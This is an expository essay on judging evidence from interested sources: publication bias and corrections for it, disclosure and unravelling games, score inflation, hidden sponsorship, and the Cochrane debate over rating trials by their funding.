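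Much depends on those assumptions. An evaluator who is uncertain how many measurements were hidden does not know how much to subtract. Di Tillio and colleagues find that the benefits remain when there is a little uncertainty, but that more uncertainty tends to harm her, and they leave the full effect as an open problem. An evaluator who does not suspect any selection may escape harm in special cases, as the filter company example illustrates. Suppose a buyer buys only after an announced pass. With one test per filter, she wrongly rejects 20 of 100 good filters and wrongly buys 20 of 100 bad ones. With up to two tests, she wrongly rejects 4 and wrongly buys 36, which is still 40 mistakes. With up to five, she makes about 67 mistakes, nearly all of them purchases of bad filters.

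The benefit also depends on the selection rule. A source that must show its best measurement does so even when the best is poor, and the evaluator learns from how good it is. But if a source shows only measurements above a fixed threshold, she sees results above that threshold whether quality is high or low, and with normal noise a higher threshold makes them less informative. Interested sources can often choose to say nothing, so their behaviour will usually be closer to the second rule.

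### What publication bias costs a scientist, and what it costs science

Scientific journals also select results, publishing mainly those that are statistically significant, meaning too far from zero to be easily put down to chance. Heesen and Bright ask how much this harms a scientist who knows about it. In their main example, each study estimates the size of an effect with normally distributed noise, and journals publish the study only if its estimate is far enough from zero in either direction.

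If studies are published only when their estimates clear the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors, a reader should correct for that selection. Before correction, a published estimate of 2.5 standard errors favours a true effect of 2 over no effect by about 20 to 1. But only 5% of studies would clear the threshold if there were no effect, compared with 52% if the effect were 2. Dividing the probability of the estimate under each hypothesis by the chance of publication under that hypothesis reduces the ratio to about 2 to 1. For an estimate of 4, the corrected ratio is about 39 to 1.

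If the true effect is 1, published estimates average about 2.45, and a reader who does not correct for selection will become more confident of that figure as she sees more data. The well-informed scientist, who corrects for it, converges on 1. She has less information than if journals had published everything, but the selection does not systematically mislead her.

A reader who knows that results were selected might even prefer the biased literature. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that a Bayesian decision-maker should always use further evidence if it is free. Heesen and Bright reply that reading a study always takes some time. They prove that, however little time it takes, a scientist who needs to know only whether an effect is positive or negative will do better with selected studies if the bar for selection is high enough. An estimate far above zero almost never comes from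 a negative effect, so one extreme result settles her question, and reading the rest would waste her time.

This favourable case depends on a publication threshold that applies equally to results in either direction. If a company publishes only large favourable effects, the reader cannot learn anything from the direction of a published result, and a higher threshold makes matters worse for her.

Heesen and Bright call their own case somewhat contrived, and they also simulated a more typical problem, in which a scientist wants to estimate the size of an effect and is penalized for large errors. They compared a well-informed reader of one significant study, a naive reader of the same study, and a reader who sees every study up to and including the significant one. Publishing everything was best when reading took no effort. For the naive reader, it stayed best at every level of reading effort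 shown in two of four settings, and up to some intermediate level in the other two.

The naive reader matters because most of the benefits of science pass through people like her. Journalists, civil servants and consultants turn research into news and policy, and they seldom know which results journals reject. Szollosi and colleagues argued in 2020 that better theories would serve researchers better than preregistration. Heesen and Bright accept for the sake of argument that scientists could correct perfectly for publication bias, but conclude that there would still be a case for preregistration or a similar policy because it would help everyone else. They do not reach a final verdict, partly because such policies could have side effects. For instance, journals that accept studies before the results are in may favour scientists who are already famous.

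### Estimating the selection rule from published results

The corrections above require a reader to know how likely each kind of result is to appear. Andrews and Kasy estimate this from the published record in two ways.

The first method uses replications, in which a new team repeats an experiment and reports whatever it finds. Without selection, and with studies of equal size, a significant original followed by an insignificant replication should be as common as the reverse. If the first pattern is much more common, journals or researchers must have been filtering the originals, and we can estimate how strongly from the size of the imbalance.

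The second method needs only the original studies. Without selection, imprecise studies should show the same spread of effects as precise ones, with more noise added. If imprecise studies with small estimates are missing, the gap shows how results were selected. This works only if true effects are not systematically larger or smaller in imprecise studies, which Andrews and Kasy acknowledge is a strong assumption. Where they could use both methods, they got similar answers.

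Either method yields only *relative* chances of publication, which are enough for the correction. The corrected estimate is the true effect at which half of published estimates would be lower than the observed one and half higher. If significant results are ten times as likely to be published as insignificant ones, an estimate of 2.5 standard errors becomes about 1.8, while an estimate of 4 hardly changes.

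In 18 laboratory experiments from two leading economics journals, significant results appeared to be over 30 times as likely to be published as insignificant ones. That figure reflects selection by the replicators as well as the journals, because the replication team chose a significant finding from each paper. Correcting for selection raised the number of 95% confidence intervals that included zero from 2 to 12. In 73 psychology studies, correction raised the number from 11 to 45.

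A third application is closer to the problem of interested sources, because researchers or journals might favour one side of the minimum-wage debate. Andrews and Kasy used 1,000 estimates from 37 studies of how minimum wages affect employment. Significant evidence of job losses was about three times as likely to appear as an insignificant result. Correcting for selection reduced the average estimated effect by more than half. Significant evidence of job *gains* seemed about 70% as likely to appear as significant evidence of losses, but the standard error was 35 percentage points, so even 1,000 estimates could not establish that a result's direction affected its chance of appearing.

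A reader judging a single company has far less data, perhaps only a handful of results. The company may also violate the basic correction's assumption that the chance of publication depends only on the result itself. For example, if it runs two tests and reports only the better one, whether the first result is published depends on the second. Andrews and Kasy offer an extension for such cases, but it requires replications.

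Their correction also takes the underlying studies as given, so it cannot make up for a test that was too easy to pass.

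## How do interested sources respond to sceptical readers?

The corrections discussed so far assume that a source's rule for selecting evidence doesn't change in response to the reader. But a company that knows its readers are suspicious of silence may share more, and a company that knows they subtract a few points from its scores may add a few. Economists study this as a game in which each side anticipates the other.

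### Why scepticism can force a source to disclose

Suppose a laboratory has scored every water filter from 1 to 5, with equally many filters at each score. Each maker knows its filter's score and can publish or withhold it, but cannot change it. Buyers pay according to the score they expect, so every maker wants buyers to expect a high score.

If no maker published its score, buyers would expect a 3, so makers with a 4 or 5 would do better by publishing. Buyers would then realise that the remaining filters scored 1, 2 or 3, for an average of 2, so makers with a 3 would publish too. The remaining filters would then average 1.5, so makers with a 2 would also publish. Only makers with a 1 would stay silent, and buyers could infer their score from that.

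Economists call this unravelling. Milgrom proved it in *Good News and Bad News* (1981) for a salesman who may report several pieces of data about his product precisely, vaguely or not at all, but may not say anything false. He credited essentially the same argument to an earlier version of Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981).

The salesman can always report everything, so the report he chooses must leave the buyer with an estimate at least as high as the full data would. But a buyer who understands his strategy is right on average. Since her estimates are never too low, they can be right on average only if they are never too high either, so she reaches the same estimate as she would have from the full data.

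Milgrom noticed another stable outcome, in which the salesman reports nothing informative and the buyer ignores whatever he reports. Neither can gain by changing alone, so blanket distrust can persist. Milgrom ruled this outcome out because a buyer with precise, verifiable data in front of her would have no good reason to ignore it.

Unravelling depends on these conditions:

- The reader can verify whatever the source shares.
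- She knows that the source has evidence.
- She knows which answer the source wants her to believe.
- Disclosing costs the source nothing.
- She can take in all the evidence.
- She draws the right conclusion from silence.

Milgrom acknowledged that his model takes verification to an extreme. The buyer can in effect check the statement "I have reported everything I know," which real readers can rarely do.

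### When the source may have nothing to show

A company might be silent because it never tested its filter. The economist Ronald Dye added this possibility to the theory in 1985, and it stops the unravelling partway.

Suppose filter quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each company has evidence of its filter's exact quality with probability p, whatever that quality is. A company without evidence cannot prove that it has none. If p = 0.9 and buyers expected a quality of 0.5 from silent companies, every company with evidence of a quality below 0.5 would hide it. The average quality of silent companies would then be about 0.30. Once buyers expected that, companies with evidence of a quality between 0.30 and 0.5 would disclose it, which would lower the average further until it settled at about 0.24.

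A company exactly at the threshold t does equally well by disclosing and by hiding, so t must equal the quality that buyers expect from a silent company:

t = [(1 − p) × 1/2 + p × t × t/2] / [(1 − p) + p × t]

The first term in the numerator represents companies without evidence, whose average quality is 1/2. The second represents those hiding evidence, whose average quality is t/2. Solving for t gives

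t = (√(1 − p) − (1 − p)) / p

| Chance that the company has evidence | Threshold, and quality expected after silence | Companies that stay silent | Silent companies that are hiding evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | almost none | all |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |

Even a 1% chance that a company has no evidence lets nearly a tenth of companies hide bad results. If the probability that a company has evidence is p = 0.9, buyers value silent companies correctly on average, but they overvalue those hiding bad results, whose average quality is 0.12, and undervalue the untested ones, whose average is 0.5. A buyer who assumed the worst about every silent company would value them all at 0, which is correct only when p = 1.

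When p rises from 0.5 to 0.9, buyers become more suspicious of silence. Rappoport (2025), in *Evidence and skepticism in verifiable disclosure games*, shows when this holds for more complicated kinds of evidence. One source can pass for another if it can look the same by withholding something. A company with a bad result can pass for an untested company, but not the reverse. A reader comes to expect *more evidence*, in Rappoport's sense, if for every such pair she raises the odds she gives the source with more to show against the one with less. Here the odds that a company has evidence rise from 1:1 to 9:1.

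Rappoport proves that a reader who expects more evidence in this sense never responds more favourably to a source than a reader who expects less, whatever evidence the source has and whatever decision the reader faces. The result assumes that the reader and the source settle on the equilibrium that is best for the reader. The converse also holds, provided the two readers consider the same kinds of source possible. If one reader always responds less favourably than the other, whatever the decision, she must expect more evidence.

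Suppose a reader raises her estimate of how many tests a company ran. Unless she now thinks two tests are more likely relative to one, and one more likely relative to none, some companies would do better with her in some decisions than with a reader who expects fewer tests. Expecting more tests on average does not guarantee both changes.

The theorem fits what criminal justice researchers call the "CSI effect". Rappoport reports a 2009 finding by Shelton, Kim and Barak that jurors who knew more about forensics were less likely to convict on the same evidence. The theorem also implies that a source gains if readers think it has little evidence. Readers will be more sceptical when a company known for keeping detailed records withholds information, so a company with bad results may prefer to seem careless. A complete public register of tests removes that advantage, because readers can see that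 the evidence exists.

A reader might also ask for interim reports instead of waiting for the final one. Rappoport finds that interim reports never help the reader if the final evidence always reveals which investigations came before it. If it does not, they help in at least some cases.

### Costs, unknown motives and limited attention

Disclosure may cost money or reveal a trade secret. If every company has evidence and disclosing it is equivalent to losing 0.1 in quality, companies with quality below 0.2 stay silent. Their average quality is 0.1, which is also what a company at 0.2 would have left after disclosing. Greater scepticism from buyers doesn't change this, because the silent companies would gain less from correcting buyers than they would lose by disclosing.

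A reader may also not know which answer a source favours. Consider an institute that always has evidence about a filter and is equally likely to be working for filter makers or for sellers of bottled water. It publishes only results above 0.5 if it works for the makers, and only results below 0.5 if it works for the sellers. It stays silent half the time, and its silence leaves the reader's estimate at 0.5. The reader's scepticism cannot push the institute to publish, because she does not know which way to be sceptical.

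Finally, the reader may not have time for all the evidence. Milgrom studied a buyer who can take in only k of the salesman's N pieces of data. In the equilibrium he found, the salesman reports the k most favourable, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. Her suspicion is justified, but the salesman no longer responds to it by reporting more data.

How much the reader learns from the best k of N results depends on the kind of data. Di Tillio and colleagues showed that selection the reader anticipates can make measurements more informative when the noise is normally distributed. But Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* that if each result can take only a limited number of values, such as pass or fail, the reader eventually learns nothing as N grows and k stays fixed, because almost every company will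 then have k excellent results to show.

### Does a rival source help?

A competitor may disclose bad results that a company withholds. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined the conventional view that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. They found that a reader who reasons strategically, and who knows the parties' interests and which facts matter, may not need competition, because unravelling can bring out the information without it. For a reader who lacks this knowledge or sophistication, competition is generally not enough, but it can be if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

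An opposing source can make up for a reader's lack of sophistication. In the example of filters scored from 1 to 5, suppose that a rival also knows the maker's score, and that the buyer believes what she reads and expects a 3 if she reads nothing. The maker will publish a 4 or 5, the rival will publish a 1 or 2, and neither will publish a 3. The buyer therefore gets the score right every time without thinking about anyone's motives.

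This works because someone wants to correct the reader whenever she would otherwise be wrong. As Gentzkow and Kamenica describe it, Milgrom and Roberts's general condition is that, whatever the truth is, some source wants it known. Competitors do not always meet this condition. Cigarette companies competed for smokers, but none of them stood to gain by showing that all cigarettes were dangerous. Vaccari (2023) adds that a reader can rely on two opposed sources when they are well informed and would lose too much by misreporting. A rival that could invent a bad score would be much less useful.

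Rival sources usually have their own evidence rather than shared data. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026), in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, study sources that may have evidence and can conceal but not falsify it. If neither disclosing nor concealing has a cost, each source uses the same threshold for disclosing evidence as it would alone, so adding a source gives the reader more evidence but doesn't make the existing sources disclose more.

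Costs change this result, and the direction depends on whether the source pays to disclose or to conceal. Their model fits the earlier example if the number between 0 and 1 is the probability that the filter works. With p = 0.9 and a single company, the thresholds are:

| Cost to the company | It discloses above | Reader's belief after silence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.1 for disclosing | 0.35 | 0.25 |
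| 0.1 for concealing | 0.15 | 0.25 |

When disclosure is costly, a company at the threshold between disclosing and staying silent thinks its filter has a 0.35 chance of working, while a reader who hears nothing from the company puts the chance at 0.25. The company expects evidence from other sources to raise the reader's estimate, on average, towards its own. Silence therefore hurts the company less when other sources provide evidence, so it discloses less. When concealment is costly, the company at the threshold puts the chance at 0.15, while a reader who hears nothing again puts it at 0.25. The company now expects outside evidence to lower the reader's estimate, so it gains less from hiding what it knows and discloses more.

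The effect comes from the company's disagreement with the reader, so it does not depend on whether the other source is an ally or an opponent. Kartik and colleagues give an example in which disclosure is costly and adding a source with the opposite bias leaves the reader worse off. Even free outside information can harm her if it is limited, because the company may respond by saying less. When concealment is costly instead, more sources always help her.

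These results assume that the sources' errors are independent and that a source values each gain in the reader's belief equally. Kartik and colleagues show that the conclusions change if the sources all have the same evidence. When disclosure is costly, they claim only that rivals can help or harm overall. To judge whether more sources will help, a reader therefore needs to know what each would lose by staying silent. In January 2015, for example, American regulators fined Honda $70 million for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims over 11 years.

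### Inflation that readers expect

Sources that can alter a result, for instance by tuning a product to the test, face a different incentive. Suppose a filter company can add b points to its score at a cost of b²/10, so each point costs more than the last. The company gains 1 for every point it adds to the reader's estimate. It keeps raising its score until the next point would cost as much as it brings in, which happens at b = 5.

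A reader who understands this subtracts 5. A filter that deserves 80 gets a reported score of 85, and she correctly estimates 80. The company has spent 2.5 on inflation without fooling anyone. But if it had reported 80, she would have estimated 75, so inflating is still its best choice. All the companies would be better off if none of them could inflate, and the reader would know just as much.

The economist Bengt Holmström analysed the same trap in managers' careers. Managers work extra hard to seem talented. Employers expect this and allow for it, so a manager who relaxes seems less talented than she is. In 1989, Jeremy Stein applied the idea to firms that raise current earnings at the expense of later ones, even though investors expect this and adjust for it.

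After subtracting 5 points, the reader should give the score full weight as evidence, unless she is unsure how much the company added. If half of companies add 10 points and half add none, and she cannot tell which are which, subtracting 5 leaves the honest companies' scores 5 points too low and the others' 5 points too high. Trusting companies more would not make them honest, because they would gain just as much from each added point if she stopped subtracting. She would have to find out which companies inflate their scores, for example by having someone else repeat the test.

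Readers' scepticism can also lead a company to do more research. *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure* (2023) summarises a 2009 model by Henry in which a source whose research is hidden may do more of it to counteract the reader's inference that it is sharing results selectively. For example, if a reader assumes that a company ran five tests, and the company runs only two and reports two passes, the reader will think it left out three results, so it may as well run the other three.

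### Hiding the funder

Readers who discount studies with an industry label give funders a reason to avoid the label. A sponsored study can pass for an independent one by omitting the funder's name, because independent researchers cannot easily prove that nobody paid them. Readers face a similar problem when a company is silent and may have no evidence to disclose.

Suppose that 60 of every 100 studies are independent and report a positive result with probability 0.8 if the product works and 0.2 if it does not. The other 40 are sponsored and report a positive result with probability 0.9 if it works and 0.6 if it does not, as in the earlier example of a company with an even chance of announcing a pass regardless of the test result. Suppose also that whether a study is sponsored or missing its label is unrelated to whether the product works.

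| Positive study | Likelihood ratio | Belief after a prior of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as sponsored | 1.5 | 0.60 |
| Unlabelled, if every sponsor is named | 4 | 0.80 |
| Unlabelled, if half of sponsored studies hide it | 2.75 | 0.73 |
| Unlabelled, if all sponsored studies hide it | 2.3 | 0.70 |

Even if every sponsor hides its name, a positive study without a label raises the reader's belief more than one with a label, so each sponsor still gains by hiding. Hiding also reduces the effect of independent researchers' studies, which raise her belief to 0.70 or 0.73 instead of 0.80. The reader applies the full discount to sponsors who name themselves, and the harsher that discount is, the more attractive hiding becomes. If she ignored labelled studies altogether, a sponsor could raise her belief from 0.5 to 0.73 by leaving its name off a positive study, assuming that half of the others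 did the same.

Penalties can deter sponsors from hiding their funding, but they have to be large if discovery is rare. When sponsorship is hidden in half of sponsored studies, hiding it raises the reader's belief that the product works by about 0.13. If one hidden sponsor in ten is discovered, the penalty must be worth more than 1.3 on the same scale. Belief ranges only from 0 (certainty that the product fails) to 1 (certainty that it works), so discrediting the one study is not enough. The penalty would have to affect something else the sponsor values, such as its reputation or its other studies.

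If the label covers only who paid for a study, a company can also evade it without breaking any rule, by supporting researchers through consulting fees, access to data or later jobs. A reader who relies on the label would then give the most weight to the companies best at evading it. This is a reason to base the discount on how likely it is that an interested party influenced the study, even when no funder is named.

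### Do people infer bad news from silence?

Unravelling also depends on readers drawing the right conclusion from silence, and experiments show that many do not. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had participants play a simple game in which a sender could disclose information to a receiver or withhold it. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld the unfavourable. Their decisions closely followed their expectations of what receivers would do, and those expectations were right on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about withheld information unless they got repeated feedback.

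Even a minority of such readers can make hiding worthwhile. In the example where qualities range from 0 to 1 and every company holds evidence, the threshold rises from 0 to 0.2 if a quarter of buyers still expect 0.5 from a silent company and the rest reason correctly. The credulous quarter then expects 0.5 from silent companies whose average quality is 0.1. They would do worse without the sceptics, who force every company above 0.2 to publish results that everyone can see.

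Farina and colleagues cite field studies of food nutrition labels and restaurant hygiene grades, which found that companies in real markets also conceal more than the theory predicts.

Their own experiment compares outright concealment with selection. A sender saw the true state of the world and N noisy signals about it, and could show up to K of the signals to a receiver. The receiver tried to guess the state, and the sender wanted the guess to be high. Both players knew N and K. The six versions of the game combined a K of 1 or 3 with an N equal to K, 10 or 50.

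Senders often hid bad signals when N equalled K, but seldom needed to when N was larger, because they had enough good signals to fill their message. Receivers partly understood this. They became more sceptical as N grew and, for the same set of signals, when the sender could have shown more. But their guesses were too high in every version. Their errors were about as large for concealed evidence as for selected evidence, and larger for both than when there was no selection. Selection did more damage overall because it was much more common.

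Receivers knew N, so their optimism cannot be due to not knowing it. Readers of real research rarely know N, though they may have more time and experience than participants in an experiment.

Senders did not fully match the theory either. When the true state was low, a minority held back high signals that would have misled the receiver. This made messages more informative than the theory predicts, especially when N was large. A reader who assumes that every interested source will deceive whenever it can may therefore be too sceptical of some of them.

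*Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* reports that senders revealed more unfavourable information when they could disclose two attributes of a product instead of one, because they expected that revealing only one would make receivers suspicious about the other. The receivers did not make this connection and did not become more suspicious.

Requiring disclosure can remedy silence but does little about selection. Farina and colleagues considered a rule requiring senders to show exactly K signals. When senders have many more than K signals, they already show K, so the rule changes almost nothing. When they have exactly K, the rule can help or harm, because it also forces senders who avoid deception to show misleading signals they would have held back. Farina and colleagues doubt that anyone could enforce a direct ban on selection, since selection is harder to detect than silence, and they warn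 that indirect measures might backfire.

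## Does the funder matter once the methods can be inspected?

A reader who can check how researchers ran a study may see no reason to ask who paid for it. In 1993 the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman gave this view its best-known slogan when he called medical journals' new practice of asking authors about their financial ties "the new McCarthyism in science." He objected that it invited readers to judge a paper by its authors' associations instead of its content.

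*Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) describes two later versions of the complaint. James Conrad and Richard Becker argued in 2011 that science assesses facts independently of the personal qualities of the person reporting them. Brain, Stavely and Ortego pointed out in 2016 that scientists in industry, government and academia come from the same universities and often the same laboratories, and concluded that distrusting only those in industry is "completely irrational".

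The strongest argument for this view seems to be that the alternative lets anyone who dislikes a result dismiss it by naming its funder, without finding a mistake. Every researcher also wants something, such as a promotion or the vindication of a favourite theory, and a rule about funding penalises only the interest that is disclosed. Finally, a reader who finds a flaw in the methods can work out how much it matters, whereas a reader who knows only the funder's name can merely suspect that there is one.

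The point about shared training answers an accusation that critics of industry funding don't need to make. *Tool for Addressing Conflicts of Interest in Trials (TACIT)* (Lundh and Hróbjartsson, 2019) quotes the Institute of Medicine's 2009 definition of a conflict of interest, which refers to circumstances that create a risk, not to anyone's character. An honest scientist can run a fair trial for a company and have no say in whether the company publishes it.

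### What an inspection would have to reveal

The dispute becomes clearer if we write down the likelihood ratio for a reader who has both the paper and the funder's name:

P(report | H, methods, funder) / P(report | not H, methods, funder)

Here "methods" means everything the paper lets a reader see. To judge a claim, the reader compares how probable this evidence would be if the claim were true with how probable it would be if the claim were false. The funder's name is irrelevant if the ratio of these two probabilities would be the same whoever had paid. In practice, that requires the paper to show everything the funder affected. The main exception is a hidden influence that changes both probabilities in the same proportion, as when a filter company runs a single test and reports a success but would have hidden a failure.

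| What a funder can affect | Can a reader see it in the paper? | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Dose and comparison treatment | Yes, if she knows the alternatives | Specialist knowledge |
| Studies the funder never shared | No | A complete register of studies |
| Analyses the researchers discarded | No | A dated protocol and the raw data |
| Altered or invented data | Rarely | An audit or a replication |
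| Who really wrote the paper | No | Contracts and drafts |
| Which researchers got the money | No | The funder's records |
| Which questions nobody studied | No | A survey of the whole field |

Someone who wants to judge work on its merits could accept the whole table and ask for the items in the last column. Tom Jefferson and colleagues reviewed the flu drug Tamiflu using its manufacturer's full study reports. They found that a reviewer with the original protocol can judge directly whether the reporting was biased, instead of guessing at the risk. But most readers have only the paper, and ratings based on papers seem to miss something. Sponsored trials favour the sponsor's product more often than other trials do, but Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical trials, found no difference in rated risk of bias between the two groups.

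### Should reviewers mark a trial down for its funding?

Cochrane's reviewers rate each trial's risk of bias as low, unclear or high in several categories, such as whether patients knew which treatment they were getting. In the 2008 edition of its handbook, Cochrane allowed reviewers to consider the sponsor's influence under "other sources of bias", but in the 2011 edition it told them not to.

In 2013 Lisa Bero, who studies industry influence on research, argued that funding should be a standard item when reviewers assess risk of bias. She wrote that her opponents assumed reviewers could identify every mechanism of bias and measure it perfectly. She thought the existing categories could not capture the bias associated with funding. She also denied that overlap between categories was a problem, since risks of bias need not be mutually exclusive.

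The statistician Jonathan Sterne took the other side in *Why the Cochrane risk of bias tool should not include funding source* (2013). He said that highly skilled professionals tend to run drug company trials, following detailed and well-documented procedures, and he saw little evidence that these trials had worse methods or more fraud. He thought the problems were mainly unreported outcomes, unreported trials and the choice of comparison treatment.

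One of his examples was a trial of the painkiller Vioxx against an older drug, naproxen. Merck, which made Vioxx, paid for the trial. Of the 13 principal authors, 11 had financial ties to Merck and the other two worked there. The trial found fewer ulcers with Vioxx but about five times as many heart attacks, a difference the authors attributed to naproxen protecting the heart. Merck withdrew Vioxx in 2004, after another trial found an increased cardiovascular risk. Sterne observed that the evidence had been "staring the scientific community in the face". An estimated 80 million people had taken Vioxx by the time Merck withdrew it.

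The case only partly supports him. In 2005 the journal's editors announced that the article had left out three heart attacks among the patients on Vioxx, and that at least two of the authors had known about them before publication. An attentive reader could have seen the danger in the published figures, but not how much worse the complete figures were.

Sterne's other main example was Tamiflu. He thought it made little sense to call the published trials biased when the fault was in the meta-analysis, which almost certainly omitted the negative ones. Suppose, as in the filter example, that a company runs five fair tests, each with a likelihood ratio of 4 for a pass and 1/4 for a failure, and publishes only the three passes. Pooling the published tests multiplies the odds by 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, but pooling all five multiplies them by only 4. A reviewer who discovers the two failures can add them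 to the analysis. Marking down the published tests would give the same answer only if she reduced each ratio from 4 to about 1.6, and she couldn't work out that reduction from those tests alone.

This favours Sterne when reviewers can find the missing studies. When they can't, the funder's identity may be their best clue to how many are missing, which favours Bero. Discarding analyses also fits her view better, because it distorts the result of the individual study.

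Sterne himself thought reviewers should consider funding. He wanted every Cochrane review to display conflicts of interest and comment on them. If most of the evidence came from a company with a stake in the answer, he thought reviewers might need to search especially hard for unreported results and examine the comparison treatments carefully. He therefore treated the funder's name as evidence too, but mainly used it to decide what reviewers should check.

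Cochrane eventually separated the question of funding from its assessment of a trial's methods. *The Cochrane risk of bias assessment tool 2 (RoB 2)* lists the current version's five categories, which do not include funding. One category, "selection of the reported result", covers choosing among several analyses. *Tool for Addressing Conflicts of Interest in Trials (TACIT) in Cochrane Reviews* (Lundh 2018) reports that Cochrane's methods group decided in 2015 to develop a separate tool for conflicts of interest. It was needed partly because reviewers disagreed on how to handle these conflicts, and 28 of 100 Cochrane reviews had included funding or conflicts in their ratings of bias.

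Cochrane's new *Tool for Addressing Conflicts of Interest in Trials (TACIT)* has reviewers answer a set of questions to judge whether there is "notable concern" about a trial's funders or researchers. They also rate the quality of the information behind that judgement. Cochrane offers reviewers an unpublished version and invites feedback. Another checklist, AMSTAR 2, is used to assess the reviews themselves, and one of its questions is whether a review reports who funded the studies it includes. The vast majority do not, according to *User experience of applying AMSTAR 2 to appraise systematic reviews*.

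None of these judgements gives a reader a number. A trial that raises notable concern might deserve half its usual weight, or nine tenths.

### Evidence about the evidence

Philosophers have mostly agreed with Bero that funding is relevant. David Resnik and Kevin Elliott suggested in 2013 that industry-funded research should get less weight. Jonathan Fuller made a more general argument in 2018, distinguishing first-order evidence, such as a trial's result, from higher-order evidence about how researchers produce results of that kind. A survey of hundreds of sponsored trials is higher-order evidence. It affects how confident a reader should be in a particular drug's trial, and therefore in the drug, although it does not show whether the drug works. Fuller concluded that the plausible explanations for the favourable results of sponsored trials should together lower our confidence in treatments,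 although he could not say by how much.

*Conflict of Interest and the Principle of Total Evidence* accepts most of this and tries to supply the missing model. It uses a network in which the truth of the hypothesis and the conflict of interest both influence the reported result, but not each other. A reader who hears only that a company paid for a trial therefore learns nothing about whether the drug works. Once she knows that the result was favourable, the funding matters because it is another possible explanation for that result.

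### A network with two paths

The full network has six yes-or-no variables: whether the treatment brings significant benefits, whether the study has a conflict of interest, whether a for-profit company sponsored it, whether its quality is high, whether it gets a high quality score, and whether it reports a benefit.

The two paths are study quality and hidden distortions. Better quality makes a favourable report more likely if the treatment works and less likely if it does not, while hidden distortions make one more likely whether or not the treatment works.

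| Quantity in the model | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| Probability that the treatment brings significant benefits | 0.001 to 0.01 |
| Probability that a study has a conflict | 0.7 to 1 |
| Probability of a for-profit sponsor, with / without a conflict | 0.9 / 0.1 |
| Probability of high quality, with / without a conflict | 0.5 to 0.9 / 0.5 |
| Probability of a high score, if quality is high / low | 0.9 / 0.3 to 0.7 |
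| Favourable results with a conflict, compared with none | 1.3 to 4 times as likely |

Some of these values come from surveys of published trials and others are rough judgements, but they suggest limits to what a reader can learn by inspection. If half of all studies are of high quality, a study with a high score has only a 56% to 75% chance of being one of them. Sponsorship is also an imperfect sign of a conflict of interest. If 70% of studies have a conflict, about a fifth of those without a for-profit sponsor still have one.

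The last row is central to the argument in *Conflict of Interest and the Principle of Total Evidence* that better studies alone cannot explain companies' more favourable results, so conflicts must also influence results directly. In the model, at most 90% of conflicted studies are of high quality, compared with 50% of the others. Even if every favourable result came from a high-quality study, study quality alone would make favourable results at most 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8 times as likely with a conflict. Surveys have reported figures as high as 4.

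The figure of 4 may not support that conclusion, because it is an odds ratio, reported in a 2003 review by Lexchin and colleagues. If 50% of unsponsored trials and 80% of sponsored ones are favourable, the odds are 1 to 1 and 4 to 1, so the odds ratio is 4. But a favourable result is then only 1.6 times as likely in a sponsored trial, which is below the limit of 1.8.

The model's other assumptions make up for this. Almost all its treatments bring no significant benefit, so most favourable results are false alarms, and better studies produce fewer false alarms. Suppose high-quality studies give false alarms for 10% of useless treatments and low-quality studies for 20%. If 90% of conflicted studies and 50% of the others are high-quality, their false-alarm rates are 11% and 15%. Better quality alone would then make favourable results *rarer* among conflicted studies, so even a figure of 1.3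 would need another explanation.

Bias is not the only possible explanation. The model assumes that companies test treatments no more promising than those other researchers test. If companies are better at choosing what to test, or wait until earlier research looks encouraging, even honest trials will give them more favourable results.

### When a conflicted study deserves more weight

As noted earlier, a conflict can make a favourable result stronger evidence. It does so when it increases detections of working treatments by a larger factor than false alarms:

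P(favourable | works, conflict) / P(favourable | useless, conflict) > P(favourable | works, no conflict) / P(favourable | useless, no conflict)

The values in this table are only illustrations.

| Study | Favourable if treatment works | Favourable if useless | Likelihood ratio | Belief after a prior of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 0.6 | 0.1 | 6 | 0.057 |
| Conflict, false alarms doubled | 0.9 | 0.2 | 4.5 | 0.043 |
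| Conflict, slightly more false alarms | 0.9 | 0.12 | 7.5 | 0.070 |

The reader should discount the study in the second row but give the one in the third row more weight than an unconflicted study. With these detection rates, a conflicted study deserves less weight than an unconflicted one if the conflict raises the false-alarm rate above 0.15. At 0.15, favourable results are 1.5 times as likely with a conflict as without one, which is within the range of 1.3 to 4.

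At the upper end of that range, a conflicted study could hardly ever deserve more weight than an unconflicted one. If favourable results were four times as likely with a conflict, even a conflicted study that detected every working treatment would provide stronger evidence only if unconflicted studies detected fewer than a quarter of those treatments. The case for giving extra weight to company research therefore depends on the sponsorship effect being small or on other studies being weak.

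*Conflict of Interest and the Principle of Total Evidence* also proves that neither quality nor conflict of interest always matters more. A poor study without a conflict may be worth more or less than a good study with one. If the reader knows the probabilities only roughly, she may not be able to determine from the model which study is worth more.

### Is a discount unfair to good studies?

The charge of "epistemic injustice" in the same draft targets proposals to treat a conflict of interest as another defect in a study's quality score. The philosopher Miranda Fricker, who popularized the term in 2007, mainly had in mind listeners whose prejudice leads them to give a speaker too little credit. A discount based on surveys of comparable trials is different because it would change if the surveys' findings did.

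Still, a discount that is right on average will be too harsh for some studies. Suppose, as in the earlier filter example, that half of all companies report honestly and half announce success regardless of their results. A reader who can't tell them apart has to give all their reports the same reduced weight. Honest researchers have reason to object to the companies that made their work hard to distinguish, but not to the reader's discount. Dropping it would make her beliefs less accurate and wouldn't help her recognise good work.

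The charge of unfairness is justified when the reader can tell the studies apart but refuses to discount the more transparent ones less. Suppose a company registered its protocol in advance, released its data and let outsiders rerun the analysis. A reader who still applies the usual discount ignores evidence that most of the usual distortions are absent. She also gives companies no reason to take these steps.

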